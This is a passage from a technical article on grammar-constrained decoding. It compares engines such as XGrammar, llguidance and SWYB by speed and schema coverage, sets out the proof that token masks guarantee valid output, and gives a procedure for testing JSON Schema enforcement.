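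An earlier tool, SynCode, prepares for every sequence of terminals up to a fixed length. With 90 terminals there are 8,100 pairs and 729,000 triples, most of which no token in the vocabulary can produce. GreatGramma saves time by including only sequences that some token can produce. Park and colleagues compared the tools on a simplified Python grammar with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The last column gives each tool's total time for the first 200-token program, excluding the time the model needs.

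| Tool | Preparation | Time per token | First program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 51 minutes |
| SynCode | 54 minutes | 0.07 seconds | 55 minutes |
| GreatGramma | 2.6 minutes | 0.03 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

Outlines was slow on grammars because its table of states works only for patterns, so the tested version checked each token against the grammar during generation. SynCode is practical for a team that uses the same grammar for months, but not if the grammar changes with every request.

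### XGrammar and llguidance

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine of the same name that reads the text byte by byte with a pushdown automaton and needs no separate lexer. The engine can decide whether most tokens are valid from the top of the stack alone. Inside a JSON string, an ordinary word is valid wherever the string appears. But the token `"]`, which closes the string and then a list, is valid only if the string is in a list, so the engine has to look further down the stack.

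With Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens need this closer check. Dong and colleagues reduced this to 120 by working out in advance what can follow each rule. For example, if only a comma or a closing bracket can come after a string, the program can reject a token that closes the string and continues with a letter. XGrammar stores the results for all other tokens in advance, one set for each position in the grammar. It also computes the mask on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the model, which is possible because the mask depends on the prefix and the grammar but not on the model's probabilities.

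The engine llguidance computes its masks during generation instead. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If no permitted text can continue with "x", it discards the whole branch starting with "x" in one step. A fast lexer handles most of the remaining checks. According to Guidance, the project that publishes the engine, only 0.1 to 1 percent of them involve the slower parser.

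### Measured speed

In July 2026, Arjmandi timed four engines on the same part of SQL, again with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

| Engine | Preparation (ms) | Median time per mask (ms) | Time that 1 percent of masks exceeded (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 1,297 | 0.007 | 15.9 |
| llguidance | 980 | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| Outlines | 13,797 | 0.062 | 0.6 |
| XGrammar | 343 | 0.589 | 31.8 |

Outlines now passes grammars to llguidance by default, so its row measures llguidance plus some extra software around it. The last column is based on about five masks per engine, so the gap between 1.2 and 0.6 is unreliable.

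In tests reported in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took about 20 milliseconds per token. The slowest median here is only 3 percent of that, and the engine may add no delay if it works while the model is running. But a mask that takes 32 milliseconds holds up the model. When a server generates many replies together, one slow mask can delay all of them unless the server lets that reply skip a turn, as GRID does.

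The llguidance documentation lists a time of about 0.05 milliseconds per token, which is in line with Arjmandi's results. For preparation, Guidance states an average of 2 milliseconds, but Arjmandi measured 980. Arjmandi's figure fell to 286 milliseconds with GPT-2's smaller vocabulary, which suggests that it includes setting up the vocabulary. A server has to do that only once per model.

Preparation time matters most for AI agents, because each request may give them a different set of software tools to call. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. The engine could never reuse a complete grammar from an earlier request, but it could reuse 80 percent of the parts. They then tested several ways to save time on a large collection of JSON Schemas, adding one method at a time.

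| Version | Preparation (ms) | Time per mask (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| All masks in advance | 4,960 | 0.05 |
| Masks computed when first needed | 612 | 0.72 |
| Also reusing parts of earlier grammars | 535 | 0.33 |
| Also storing repetition compactly | 5 | 0.13 |

The last step helps with rules such as a maximum length of 500 characters. A simple translation needs a separate state for each character, while the compact version uses a few states and a counter. For a 200-token reply, the final version takes about 31 milliseconds in total, while the version that prepares everything takes almost five seconds. At these rates, full preparation would save time only after about 61,000 tokens with the same grammar.

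Li and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds of preparation for tool calls with XGrammar-2 and more than 1,000 with the original XGrammar. They also found that llguidance took about 0.25 milliseconds per token with one tool-call format and more than 1 millisecond with another, far more than in Arjmandi's test.

A grammar can change while the model is writing. For example, when a program declares a new variable, later lines may use its name. Most engines must then rebuild their checker and reread the whole prefix. Hua and colleagues built GramDelta, which keeps its earlier parsing results and updates only the parts the new rules affect. They tested it on texts of about 8,000 tokens with 32 grammar changes, using the 8-billion-parameter model.

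| Engine | Time for one change (ms) | Average time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 19.6 |
| GramDelta | 3.8 | 21.2 |
| llguidance | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| XGrammar | 500.7 | 125.0 |

With few or no changes, llguidance and XGrammar added less delay than GramDelta.

In each of these comparisons, the developers of the engine that performed best ran the test and chose the grammars. The shop should therefore time the engines on its own schema, measuring preparation time separately from time per token and checking the slowest mask times as well as the median.

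### Equivalent grammars with different costs

Two grammars that permit exactly the same texts always give the same masks, because a mask depends only on which prefixes are viable. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove this and show that the cost of computing the masks can still differ. One of their examples is the set of texts with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A single symbol S can describe it:

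S → a S b | nothing

A standard translation turns this grammar into a pushdown automaton with 8 states. If the grammar uses a second symbol, equivalent to S, inside the outer pair, the automaton has 15 states but accepts the same texts.

Ambiguity can require much more computation. If the grammar for sums had used the rule "sum → sum + sum | value", it would permit the same sums, but `1+2+3` would have two readings, one grouping the first two numbers and the other the last two. A sum of ten numbers would have 4,862 readings.

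Alpay and Senturk analyse a similar rule that builds a text by joining any two shorter ones. If an engine keeps a record of every possible reading, the t-th character adds t(t − 1)/2 entries, which is 45 for the tenth character and 499,500 for the thousandth. With an equivalent grammar that adds one character at a time, the work per character stays constant. An engine that doesn't record every reading may avoid some of the extra work, but writing the grammar without the ambiguity is safer, as in "sum → value | value + sum".

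## Establishing that the output is certain to be valid

Unlike soft control, a token mask can rule out every unwanted output, and a short proof shows why. The guarantee depends on a program classifying every prefix correctly and on the model finishing its output.

### The proof

Let L be the set of permitted outputs. As before, a prefix is viable if it can be completed into a text in L. A text already in L is also viable, since nothing needs to be added.

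Bhat and colleagues describe a correct checker as sound and complete. It is sound if every token it allows after a viable prefix produces another viable prefix, and complete if it allows every token that does so. The checker must allow the end token exactly when the text so far is in L.

Alpay and Senturk prove the guarantee in a few lines, which come down to this:

1. At the start the prefix is empty. It is viable as long as L contains at least one text.
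2. A sound mask allows only tokens that keep a viable prefix viable, so the prefix is viable at every step.
3. The mask allows the end token only when the text so far is in L. Any output that ends with the end token is therefore in L.

The end-token rule alone ensures that every finished output is valid. Soundness keeps a valid ending possible, and completeness keeps the decoder from getting stuck. After a viable prefix, either the text is already valid and the model may stop, or the text can be completed and a complete mask allows the next token of that completion.

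The proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so the guarantee holds however weak the model or misleading the prompt. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can't replace the mask, because it still leaves every token with a nonzero probability.

The argument holds only if a program can decide whether a prefix is viable, the model's vocabulary can spell the completions, generation reaches the end token before anything stops it, and the code that computes the mask is correct.

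### What a faulty mask does

The refund pattern and its small vocabulary show what happens when a checker makes a mistake.

| Mistake | Result | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allows `12` after `5.1` | `5.112`, which nothing can complete | The decoder has no token left to choose |
| Allows the end token after `12.5` | `12.5` as a finished amount | The next program rejects it |
| Masks `12` after `5.` | The model can never write `5.12` | No error, but some amounts never appear |

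Amounts that the mask wrongly blocks are the hardest to notice, because every output is still valid. Even a mask that permitted only the amount `0` would pass every test of validity. If a refund should be 5.12 but the mask blocks that amount, the model has to write a different one, and the shop's software will accept it.

### Deciding whether a prefix is viable

A program can find the live and dead states of a finite automaton before generation starts. It marks the states in which a text may end, then repeatedly marks any state with a step to a marked state until it finds no more. The marked states are live and the rest are dead. A prefix is viable if it leads to a live state.

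A program can also decide the question for any context-free grammar. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) relies on two standard results. The first is that the permitted texts that contain given pieces in a given order, such as all sums that begin with `((1`, form a context-free language. The second is that a program can tell whether a grammar produces any text in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the grammar's size. The program starts with the symbols that can produce text directly, then adds the symbols that can produce text by way of those, until it reaches the grammar's start symbol or finds no more to add.

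This check catches schemas that no finite document can satisfy, which are easy to write by accident. Suppose every `person` object must have a `parent` field containing another `person`. A checker that tested only whether the next character fits the current rule would accept each opening brace and let the model nest one `person` inside another until it ran out of space.

Other rules are easy to check on a finished text and hard to check on a prefix. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One example is

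(A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ A₃) ∧ (A₁ ∨ ¬A₄), followed by 1101

The digits make A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. Both brackets contain A₁, so the whole formula is true and the text is permitted. A program can check this quickly.

Now suppose the model has written only the formula. This prefix is viable if at least one combination of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a combination exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem. Four variables have 16 combinations, and 50 have more than 10¹⁵. Modern solvers handle many large formulas quickly, but no known method is fast for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

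Under a somewhat stronger version of that belief, Lin and colleagues prove that no standard language model can give positive probability to exactly these texts and zero to all others, unless its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. More training doesn't help, but putting the values first would, because the checker would then only have to make sure that each bracket contained something true before it closed. A team that designs its own format can sometimes avoid a hard viability problem by reordering the fields.

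For some rules, no program can always decide whether a prefix is viable. One such rule requires a text to consist of a computer program followed by the number of steps it runs before it stops. A finished text can be checked by running the program for that many steps. But if the model has written only the program, the prefix is viable only if the program eventually stops, and it follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. The same kind of limit applies to completing ordinary code, which Nagy and colleagues studied.

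A team with such a rule can still guarantee valid output in two ways. It can enforce a stricter rule with a viability test that a program can compute, such as one that allows only a small subset of a programming language, but then the model can't write some valid outputs. Or it can use rejection sampling, which means generating whole outputs, testing each one and returning the first that passes. This takes 1,000 attempts on average if one output in 1,000 passes, but only two if half of them pass, so Kim and colleagues first train the model to produce valid outputs more often. Everything that rejection sampling returns is valid, but it may return nothing in the time available.

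### Spelling the rest of the output

A checker that works with characters may accept a prefix that no sequence of tokens can complete. Suppose a vocabulary contains only `12`, `50`, `.` and `.5`. After `12`, the checker accepts `.5` because `12.50` is a permitted amount, but no token supplies the single `0` needed to complete it.

The usual solution is a vocabulary that contains every character, or every byte, as its own token. The model can then spell any completion, one character at a time if necessary. Bhat and colleagues explicitly assume this in their proof.

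Other decoding settings can remove every token that the mask allows. In the earlier example, the end token was the most likely token after `12.5`, but the pattern required another digit. If the decoder kept only the most likely token and then applied the mask, no tokens would remain. The decoder should apply the mask first and then choose among the remaining tokens.

### Finishing before the limit

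Most systems limit the number of tokens in a reply. An ordinary mask does not account for this limit, so it may allow a token that can lead to a valid output only by using more tokens than the model has left.

Suppose the model is writing a sum with brackets and has reached `((1` with three tokens left, including the end token. The grammar permits another digit, a plus sign or a closing bracket. Whichever the model chooses, two tokens will remain. If every token is a single character, the possibilities are:

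| Next token | Shortest way to finish | Tokens needed | Enough room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | `)`, end token | 2 | Yes |
| `2` | `)`, `)`, end token | 3 | No |
| `+` | `1`, `)`, `)`, end token | 4 | No |

Only the closing bracket is safe. If the vocabulary also had the token `))`, the model could write the `2` as well, because it could then finish the sum with `))` and the end token. Writing the plus sign would still leave it one token short.

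The general rule uses d, the smallest number of tokens, including the end token, needed to complete a valid output from a given prefix. With K tokens left, the mask allows a token only if d is at most K − 1 after adding it. If d is at most K before the choice, the first token of a shortest completion always qualifies. The decoder therefore always finishes in time if the limit is long enough for the shortest valid output.

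In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to context-free grammars. A pushdown automaton's stack can grow without limit, so no table can hold every distance. Their program, SWYB, calculates distances for stacks up to a chosen height and works out some others during generation. It favours tokens that bring the output closer to its end and discards any continuation that it can't show to fit. This makes it sound but not complete, since the height limit means it may discard a continuation that would have fitted.

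They tested it on 100 requests for JSON documents, with a limit of 120 tokens. They then raised the limit for other engines. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Engine | Valid JSON, 120 tokens | Valid JSON, 512 tokens | Fits the schema, 120 tokens | Fits the schema, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96 | 98 | 89 | 90 |
| Outlines | 94 | 99 | 90 | 91 |
| SynCode | 88 | 100 | 79 | 83 |
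| SWYB | 100 | not tested | 100 | not tested |

Raising the token limit fixed most of the broken JSON but few of the schema errors. Collura and colleagues argue that the other engines keep opening new structures because they have no signal for when to start closing the open ones. That can explain truncated documents, but not SynCode's results at 512 tokens, where every document was valid JSON but 17 percent didn't fit the schema. By the proof above, a sound mask built from the full schema can't produce a finished document that violates it. SynCode's mask must therefore have enforced a looser rule than the schema, or enforced the schema incorrectly.

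SynCode sometimes failed to end its output. When the limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its average time per document rose nearly in proportion, from 13 to 114 seconds, so some outputs evidently continued to the limit.

SWYB took about four seconds per document, compared with 1.7 without any constraint. Preparation took 0.3 seconds for a typical JSON grammar but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries.

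Every SQL query from SWYB was grammatical, but only 61 percent returned the right result with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy also depended on how SWYB chose among valid tokens. To save time, it considers only the model's most likely tokens, plus some that the automaton proposes so that the query can always be finished. With Llama 3.2 3B, 26 percent of queries returned the right result when SWYB kept one candidate text during generation, and 51 percent when it kept four. With only one, it more often had to take a token that the automaton proposed and to which the model gave a low probability.

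Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, tested much tighter limits. They used a simpler kind of parser that is sufficient for JSON and makes the remaining distance quick to estimate. For each of 100 requests, they allowed only 10 percent more tokens than the reference answer contained. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Engine | Valid JSON (%) | Same content as the reference (%) | Time per token (ms) |
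|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| SynCode | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Outlines | 36 | 22 | 459 |
| TruncProof | 100 | 21 | 26 |
| TruncProof with tree search | 100 | 58 | 518 |

The older engines failed mainly because the model used up its tokens on spaces and line breaks. Prompting the model for compact output raised XGrammar's result only from 5 to 8 percent.

TruncProof made every document valid, but on its own it produced no more correct documents than Outlines did. When tokens run short, it has to close the document even if the model hasn't finished. The shop's `message` field might then contain only `"Your parcel is"`, which is a valid string. The shop's software won't detect this problem, because closing early doesn't cause an error the way breaking off in the middle does. Tree search, which tries out continuations to the end before choosing each token, recovered many correct answers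 but took 20 times as long.

It is usually simpler to restrict the document's length and set a generous token limit than to calculate distances. The shop can set a maximum length for `message` and forbid optional spaces in the grammar. Each ordinary token adds at least one byte, so if the longest permitted document has 700 bytes, it needs at most 701 tokens, including the end token. A limit of 701 tokens or more therefore prevents a cut-off.

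### Refusals and interrupted replies

If a provider runs the model and the mask, the proof applies only when the reply ends with the end token while the mask is in force. A reply cut off by the token limit or a lost connection may be only a viable prefix, so the shop's software should check why generation stopped before it reads a document.

Another problem arises when a customer asks for something the model won't help with, because a strict mask leaves no room for a plain sentence of refusal. The model has to put the refusal into the `message` field and still supply a product and a delivery date, which it may invent. A service can avoid this by letting the model refuse outside the required format, but then the reply isn't the kind of document the shop asked for. The same is true if a separate safety filter blocks or replaces the reply.

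The shop's software needs a way to handle these replies other than treating them as faulty JSON and repeating the request. The shop can also add a `status` field to its schema with the values `answered` and `declined`, and require the product and date only when the status is `answered`. The schema then permits a refusal in this form, so the guarantee covers it.

### A checker with a machine-checked proof

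The proof assumes that the checker computes the right mask, and fast checkers are complicated programs. According to Bhat and colleagues, Park and colleagues had earlier tested published engines and found that some produced text outside the grammar, masked tokens they should have allowed, or never finished preparing some simple grammars. XGrammar couldn't compile one of the test grammars and crashed or ran endlessly on others.

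Bhat and colleagues therefore wrote a version of GreatGramma's checker in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. They proved that this version is sound and complete and handles the end token correctly. To their knowledge, this is the first such proof for a whole grammar-based decoding algorithm.

While working on it, they found a mistake in the published algorithm. The pattern `(ab)*a` permits `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on, always with an `a` at the end. Its automaton has two states:

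| State | After `a` | After `b` | Can the text end here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | State 1 | – | No |
| 1 | – | State 0 | Yes |

GreatGramma also has to allow the end token when no terminal is under way, for example before the first character. The published version did this by allowing the end token in the automaton's starting state, state 0. But `ab` leads back to state 0 in the middle of a terminal, so the checker accepted `ab` as complete. The corrected version has a separate starting state that the automaton never returns to. For many common patterns, including the one for refund amounts, the original automaton never returns to its starting state either, so tests with those patterns wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

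The proof also revealed an unstated assumption in the original paper. GreatGramma looks only one terminal beyond those that a token completes, so it assumes that the model can write any later terminals the parser needs. This is true if the language has a universal separator, a whitespace character that ends any terminal and that the parser ignores.

For example, suppose a grammar requires two words in a row, where a word is any series of letters and spaces are not allowed. If the model writes `a`, the checker allows it because the parser can still accept a second word. But if the model then adds `b`, the lexer reads `ab` as one word, and the same happens with every further letter, so no text can satisfy the grammar. If the grammar used a space to separate words, `a b` would be valid.

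In JSON, whitespace between terminals has no meaning, so a newline can serve as the separator. Python and YAML may not meet the condition, because line breaks and indentation are part of their structure. If they don't, the proof doesn't apply, although the checker may still work.

The other assumptions are easier to meet. No terminal may be empty, every character must be a token, and neither the lexer nor the parser may have states from which no valid ending is possible. Each new grammar needs its own proof that it satisfies the assumptions. Bhat and colleagues gave such a proof for a simple form of JSON.

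The theorem covers the Lean program, not the code that a busy server would run. One of the program's searches can take exponential time because it was written to be easier to reason about. The theorem also doesn't cover the translation of a grammar into a lexer and parser. If the shop misspells a field name in its schema, even a perfect checker will enforce the misspelling. Running each finished document through an ordinary JSON parser and schema validator takes little time and catches many of the errors that the proof doesn't rule out.

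### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. Ordinary checkers can't judge the unfinished output because they need text without gaps. Without constraints, these models make many formal errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, found syntax errors in 23.8 percent of the C++ programs from one leading 7-billion-parameter model.

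The definition of viability extends to text with gaps, which is viable if some way of filling the gaps gives a permitted output. For example, `int □ () { □ 2; }` is viable as C++ because it can become `int main() { return 2; }`. The proof also still holds, because a text that is viable after every change and has no gaps at the end must be a permitted output. However, the difficulty of deciding viability changes.

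Finite automata remain manageable because a program can go through the blanks one position at a time and track which states the automaton could be in. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the output will match any pattern a finite automaton can describe, but it doesn't cover context-free grammars.

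Mündler and colleagues enforce a grammar by checking whether any text it permits contains the pieces written so far in the right order. If none does, their program rejects the model's latest token and has the model generate another. They report nearly perfect syntax in C++, JSON and a notation for chemical molecules, with generation taking less than twice as long on average. They say valid output is guaranteed unless sampling runs out of time.

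Their test allows any amount of text in each gap, but a diffusion model has a fixed number of blanks. Zhang and colleagues give an example in C, where a `for` statement needs two semicolons inside its brackets. If the model has written `for (` and proposes to put `)` two places further on, only one blank is left between the brackets. One token is normally too few for two semicolons, but the test accepts the proposal because it allows any number of tokens there. The length problem therefore occurs in the middle of a text as well as at its end.

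Zhang and colleagues use the fact that a diffusion model predicts all its blanks at once. When the model proposes a token, their program, LAVE, fills the blanks before the last written token in several ways, sampled from these predictions. An ordinary parser then checks whether any of the resulting prefixes can be completed. If any can, LAVE accepts the proposal, because it has found an actual way to continue with the right number of tokens in each gap.

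This makes the check sound but not complete, because all the samples may fail even though another filling would work. In a test on C++ programs with about a fifth of the tokens blanked out, ten samples included a valid filling in 98.1 percent of cases with one model and 97.3 percent with another. When the model gets stuck after repeated rejections, LAVE adjusts the text so that the model can continue.

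LAVE raised the share of syntactically correct outputs to almost 100 percent in nearly all settings across four models and five benchmarks. The remaining failures occur partly because Zhang and colleagues define a viable prefix without regard to the maximum output length, so the text can run out of blanks before it is complete.

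## Choosing and testing a JSON Schema engine

A mask guarantees only the rules that the engine enforces, and few engines enforce all of JSON Schema. Some reject a schema they can't handle. Others accept it and ignore or loosen part of it, which is harder to notice because the output is still valid JSON.

### Why JSON Schema is harder than JSON

JSON has a short grammar for brackets, quotation marks, commas and values. JSON Schema adds keywords that restrict which fields and values may appear, and some of these are hard to turn into a mask. Suppose the shop wants a refund amount to be either a whole number or a decimal, and writes:

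```json
{"oneOf": [{"type": "integer"}, {"type": "number"}]}
```

`oneOf` requires a value to fit exactly one of the listed schemas. Here `12.5` is valid because it fits only `number`, but `12` is invalid because every integer is also a number, so it fits both `integer` and `number`. An engine that treats `oneOf` like `anyOf`, which requires at least one match, will let the model write `12`. A validator, which checks finished documents against a schema, will then reject it. The shop should have used `anyOf`, or simply `number`.

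Engines often omit or approximate these keywords:

| Keyword | What it requires | Why it is hard to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| `oneOf` | The value fits exactly one of several schemas | The checker has to follow every alternative and exclude overlaps |
| `uniqueItems` | No two items in a list are equal | The checker has to remember all earlier items |
| `if` and `then` | One field's value decides the rules for another | The checker has to remember the first value |
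| `format` | The string is a date, an email address and so on | Each format has its own grammar |
| `minimum` | The number is at least a given size | The engine has to turn a rule about size into a rule about digits |

The last of these is tedious rather than impossible. For whole numbers of at least 18, the pattern `1[89]|[2-9]\d|[1-9]\d\d+` is enough.

JSON Schema lets fields come in any order, which causes trouble even in simple schemas. After each field, the checker has to track which required fields are still missing. The fields already written can form 8 different sets when 3 are required, and more than a million when 20 are. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, prove that a finite automaton for k required fields in any order needs at least 2ᵏ states, and that a context-free grammar also grows exponentially. Many engines therefore fix the order, which excludes valid documents.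 DConstrain, an engine for diffusion models, instead keeps a list of the written fields during generation. On a benchmark of tool calls, one model's accuracy was 37 percent with a fixed order and 82 percent when fields could come in any order.

### Three offers that are easy to confuse

A service that advertises JSON output may be offering any of the following:

- A request in the prompt: the model reads the schema and usually follows it, but nothing enforces it.
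- JSON mode: a mask or similar mechanism ensures valid JSON, but the fields can be anything. `{"answer": "Your parcel is late"}` would pass, although the shop's software expects `message`, `product` and `delivery_date`.
- Schema enforcement: the engine builds the mask from the schema that the user supplies.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* recommends schema enforcement over JSON mode wherever both are available. It also warns that in JSON mode, the prompt still has to ask for JSON. Otherwise the model may write spaces until it reaches the token limit, because JSON mode always permits them.

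The choice of mask affects whether the output is correct as well as how it is formatted. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares no mask, a mask that allows only valid JSON, and a mask that allows only JSON matching the given schema. It uses 100 requests and counts an output as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. Every model did best with the schema mask and worst with no mask.

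### JSONSchemaBench

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from real software, such as function signatures, configuration files and projects on GitHub. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the one in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally) and the services of OpenAI and Google. They define three kinds of coverage:

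- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine processes without an error.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the experiment fits the schema.
- True coverage is the share for which the engine permits exactly the documents that the schema permits.

Users need true coverage, but a test can't measure it directly because a schema may permit infinitely many documents. The compliance rate, which is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, estimates how reliable the engine is once it has accepted a schema.

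For the open-source engines, Geng and colleagues generated one output per schema with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They allowed 40 seconds for preparation and 40 for generation. The table shows the results, in percent, for function signatures and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Signatures: declared | Signatures: empirical | Large schemas: declared | Large schemas: empirical | Large schemas: compliance |
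|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 | 63 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 | 41 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| Google | 86 | 86 | under 1 | – | – |
| No mask | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 | 13 |

OpenAI accepted few of the large schemas, but all its outputs for them were valid. XGrammar accepted far more, but fewer than half of its outputs were valid. OpenAI and Google ran on their own models, so their empirical coverage isn't directly comparable with that of the other engines.

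The last row shows a weakness of empirical coverage. Without a mask, nothing enforces the schema, yet 90 percent of the outputs for function signatures were valid because the model followed the prompt. An engine that skipped a rule could score well for the same reason. Empirical coverage can also be too low, as it was for Outlines, which scored poorly mainly because it ran out of time.

Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid documents. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid document, and under-constrained if it allows an invalid one. Out of 43 feature categories, XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and was under-constrained in 1. For the shop, a compilation error is better than an under-constrained engine, since the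 error appears before any customer gets a reply.

These figures come from software released in late 2024. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and Guidance did best on it, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Newer engine tests

Li and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 prepares most JSONSchemaBench schemas in under a millisecond, but XGrammar's coverage still had gaps in 2026.

*STAGE* (2026) tests the XGrammar engine in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas, and the other 53 used `format`, `multipleOf` or `uniqueItems`. On the schemas that compiled, the mask raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 92.1 to 95.2 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model. Only 0.2 percent of the outputs failed to parse as JSON, so cut-off documents can't explain most of the remaining errors. Like SynCode in the earlier test, XGrammar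 must have enforced looser rules than some of the schemas it accepted.

In the same test, the mask lowered schema validity by four percentage points for a model that its developers had trained for the task. That comparison included all 851 schemas, so the ones that XGrammar couldn't compile may account for some of the drop.

### What the providers enforce

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept a schema for the model's replies, but each supports a different subset of JSON Schema. The table is based on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, and Google's *Structured outputs* and *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

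| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Rejected | Supported |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Rejected | Supported |
| Optional fields | Every field is required, but may be null | Up to 24 per request | Supported |
| Order of fields | As in the schema | Required fields first | As in the schema |

OpenAI's support has grown quickly. The checklist that Geng and colleagues compiled from documentation in late 2024 showed no support for patterns or number ranges. OpenAI's documentation now lists both, along with `multipleOf` and limits on list length, though not for fine-tuned models. It doesn't list `oneOf` or `uniqueItems`. A schema can have up to 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 permitted values across all its lists of options. A shop with 3,000 products therefore couldn't put its whole stock list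 in the schema, but it could instead include just the products in the customer's order.

Anthropic rejects limits on string length and accepts only 0 or 1 as the minimum length of a list. To limit complexity, it allows at most 16 fields that accept several types in each request and stops preparing the grammar after 180 seconds. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so making fields required is one of the easiest ways to simplify a schema. Anthropic stores the prepared grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but a stock list that changes with every customer would not benefit because each list makes a new schema.

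Most of Anthropic's client libraries remove unsupported rules from a schema before sending it and describe them to the model in words. Only some of the libraries then check the reply against the original schema. A programmer who writes `minimum: 0` may therefore get only a request to the model instead of a guarantee, without seeing any error.

Another exception is the capitalization of values in a permitted list, which Anthropic doesn't guarantee. If the schema lists "Blue mug", the model might return "Blue Mug", with no error and a normal stop signal. The shop's software should therefore ignore capitalization when it looks up a product.

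Google is less precise about its schema limits. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on its developer forum, quotes a warning that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas and complains that the documentation gives no threshold.

For tool calls, OpenAI and Anthropic enforce the schema if the developer sets `strict` to true. Anthropic allows up to 20 strict tools per request. Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, has the same setting. Bedrock returns an error if a schema uses unsupported features, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. *Supported JSON Schema Features*, from dottxt, the company behind Outlines, describes an error that also identifies the unsupported part.

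When OpenAI introduced strict schemas in 2024, it left the setting off by default. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, explained that the first request with a new schema is slow and that some schemas aren't supported. He added that strict schemas make failures rarer but worse, because the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

Developers who run open models themselves also have to check that constrained decoding is enabled. According to *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*, by the hosting company Ubicloud, vLLM added constrained decoding for tool calls in version 0.31, but the operator has to turn it on. Ubicloud had previously maintained its own version of vLLM for this purpose. With the feature on, all tool calls from newer Kimi and DeepSeek models matched their schemas.

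### Choosing from a list in one pass

If the shop only needs one of a few known answers, the model doesn't have to write JSON. *Jev means structured output is interesting again* (Goedecke, 2026) describes Jev, a model that takes a question and a list of options and returns one of them. Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds because it processes everything in a single pass instead of generating brackets, field names and values token by token.

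Goedecke points out that an ordinary model can do nearly the same. The program writes the JSON up to the opening quotation mark of the answer, then lets the model generate one token from the permitted options. If the options are longer than a token, the program can number them and ask for the number. The shop could use this to sort messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other", though the model can still pick the wrong option.

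### A test procedure

The shop can test an engine with its own schema in four steps:

1. Submit the schema and confirm that the engine accepts it. If a client library sends the request, print the schema that it actually sends.
2. Generate several hundred outputs from varied prompts. Some prompts should ask for something the schema forbids, such as a negative refund, because a model that behaves well can hide a missing rule. Count refusals and cut-off replies separately.
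3. Check every finished output with a validator that isn't part of the engine. Geng and colleagues used the Python library jsonschema, which checks the `format` keyword only if the user turns that check on.
4. Split valid documents into tokens and pass them through the mask one token at a time. The mask should allow each token and then the end token. Do the same with invalid documents, which the mask should block before they can end.

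If n independent outputs all satisfy the schema, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or below 1 percent for 300 outputs. This bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

Only the last step reveals an over-constrained engine, such as one that never allows an accent in a customer's name. Good test documents include the smallest and largest permitted values, empty lists, unusual characters and every combination of optional fields that the shop expects. They should also vary in spacing and field order. The shop can usually ignore a block that affects only spacing, but a blocked field order may matter if the model tends to use that order.

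Geng and colleagues published code for this step that works with four open-source engines. The shop can't see a hosted service's mask, but it can ask the model to copy a valid document exactly. If the copy differs from the original only when enforcement is on, the mask is probably the cause. Since engines change quickly, the shop should repeat the tests after each update.

### When validation with retries is better

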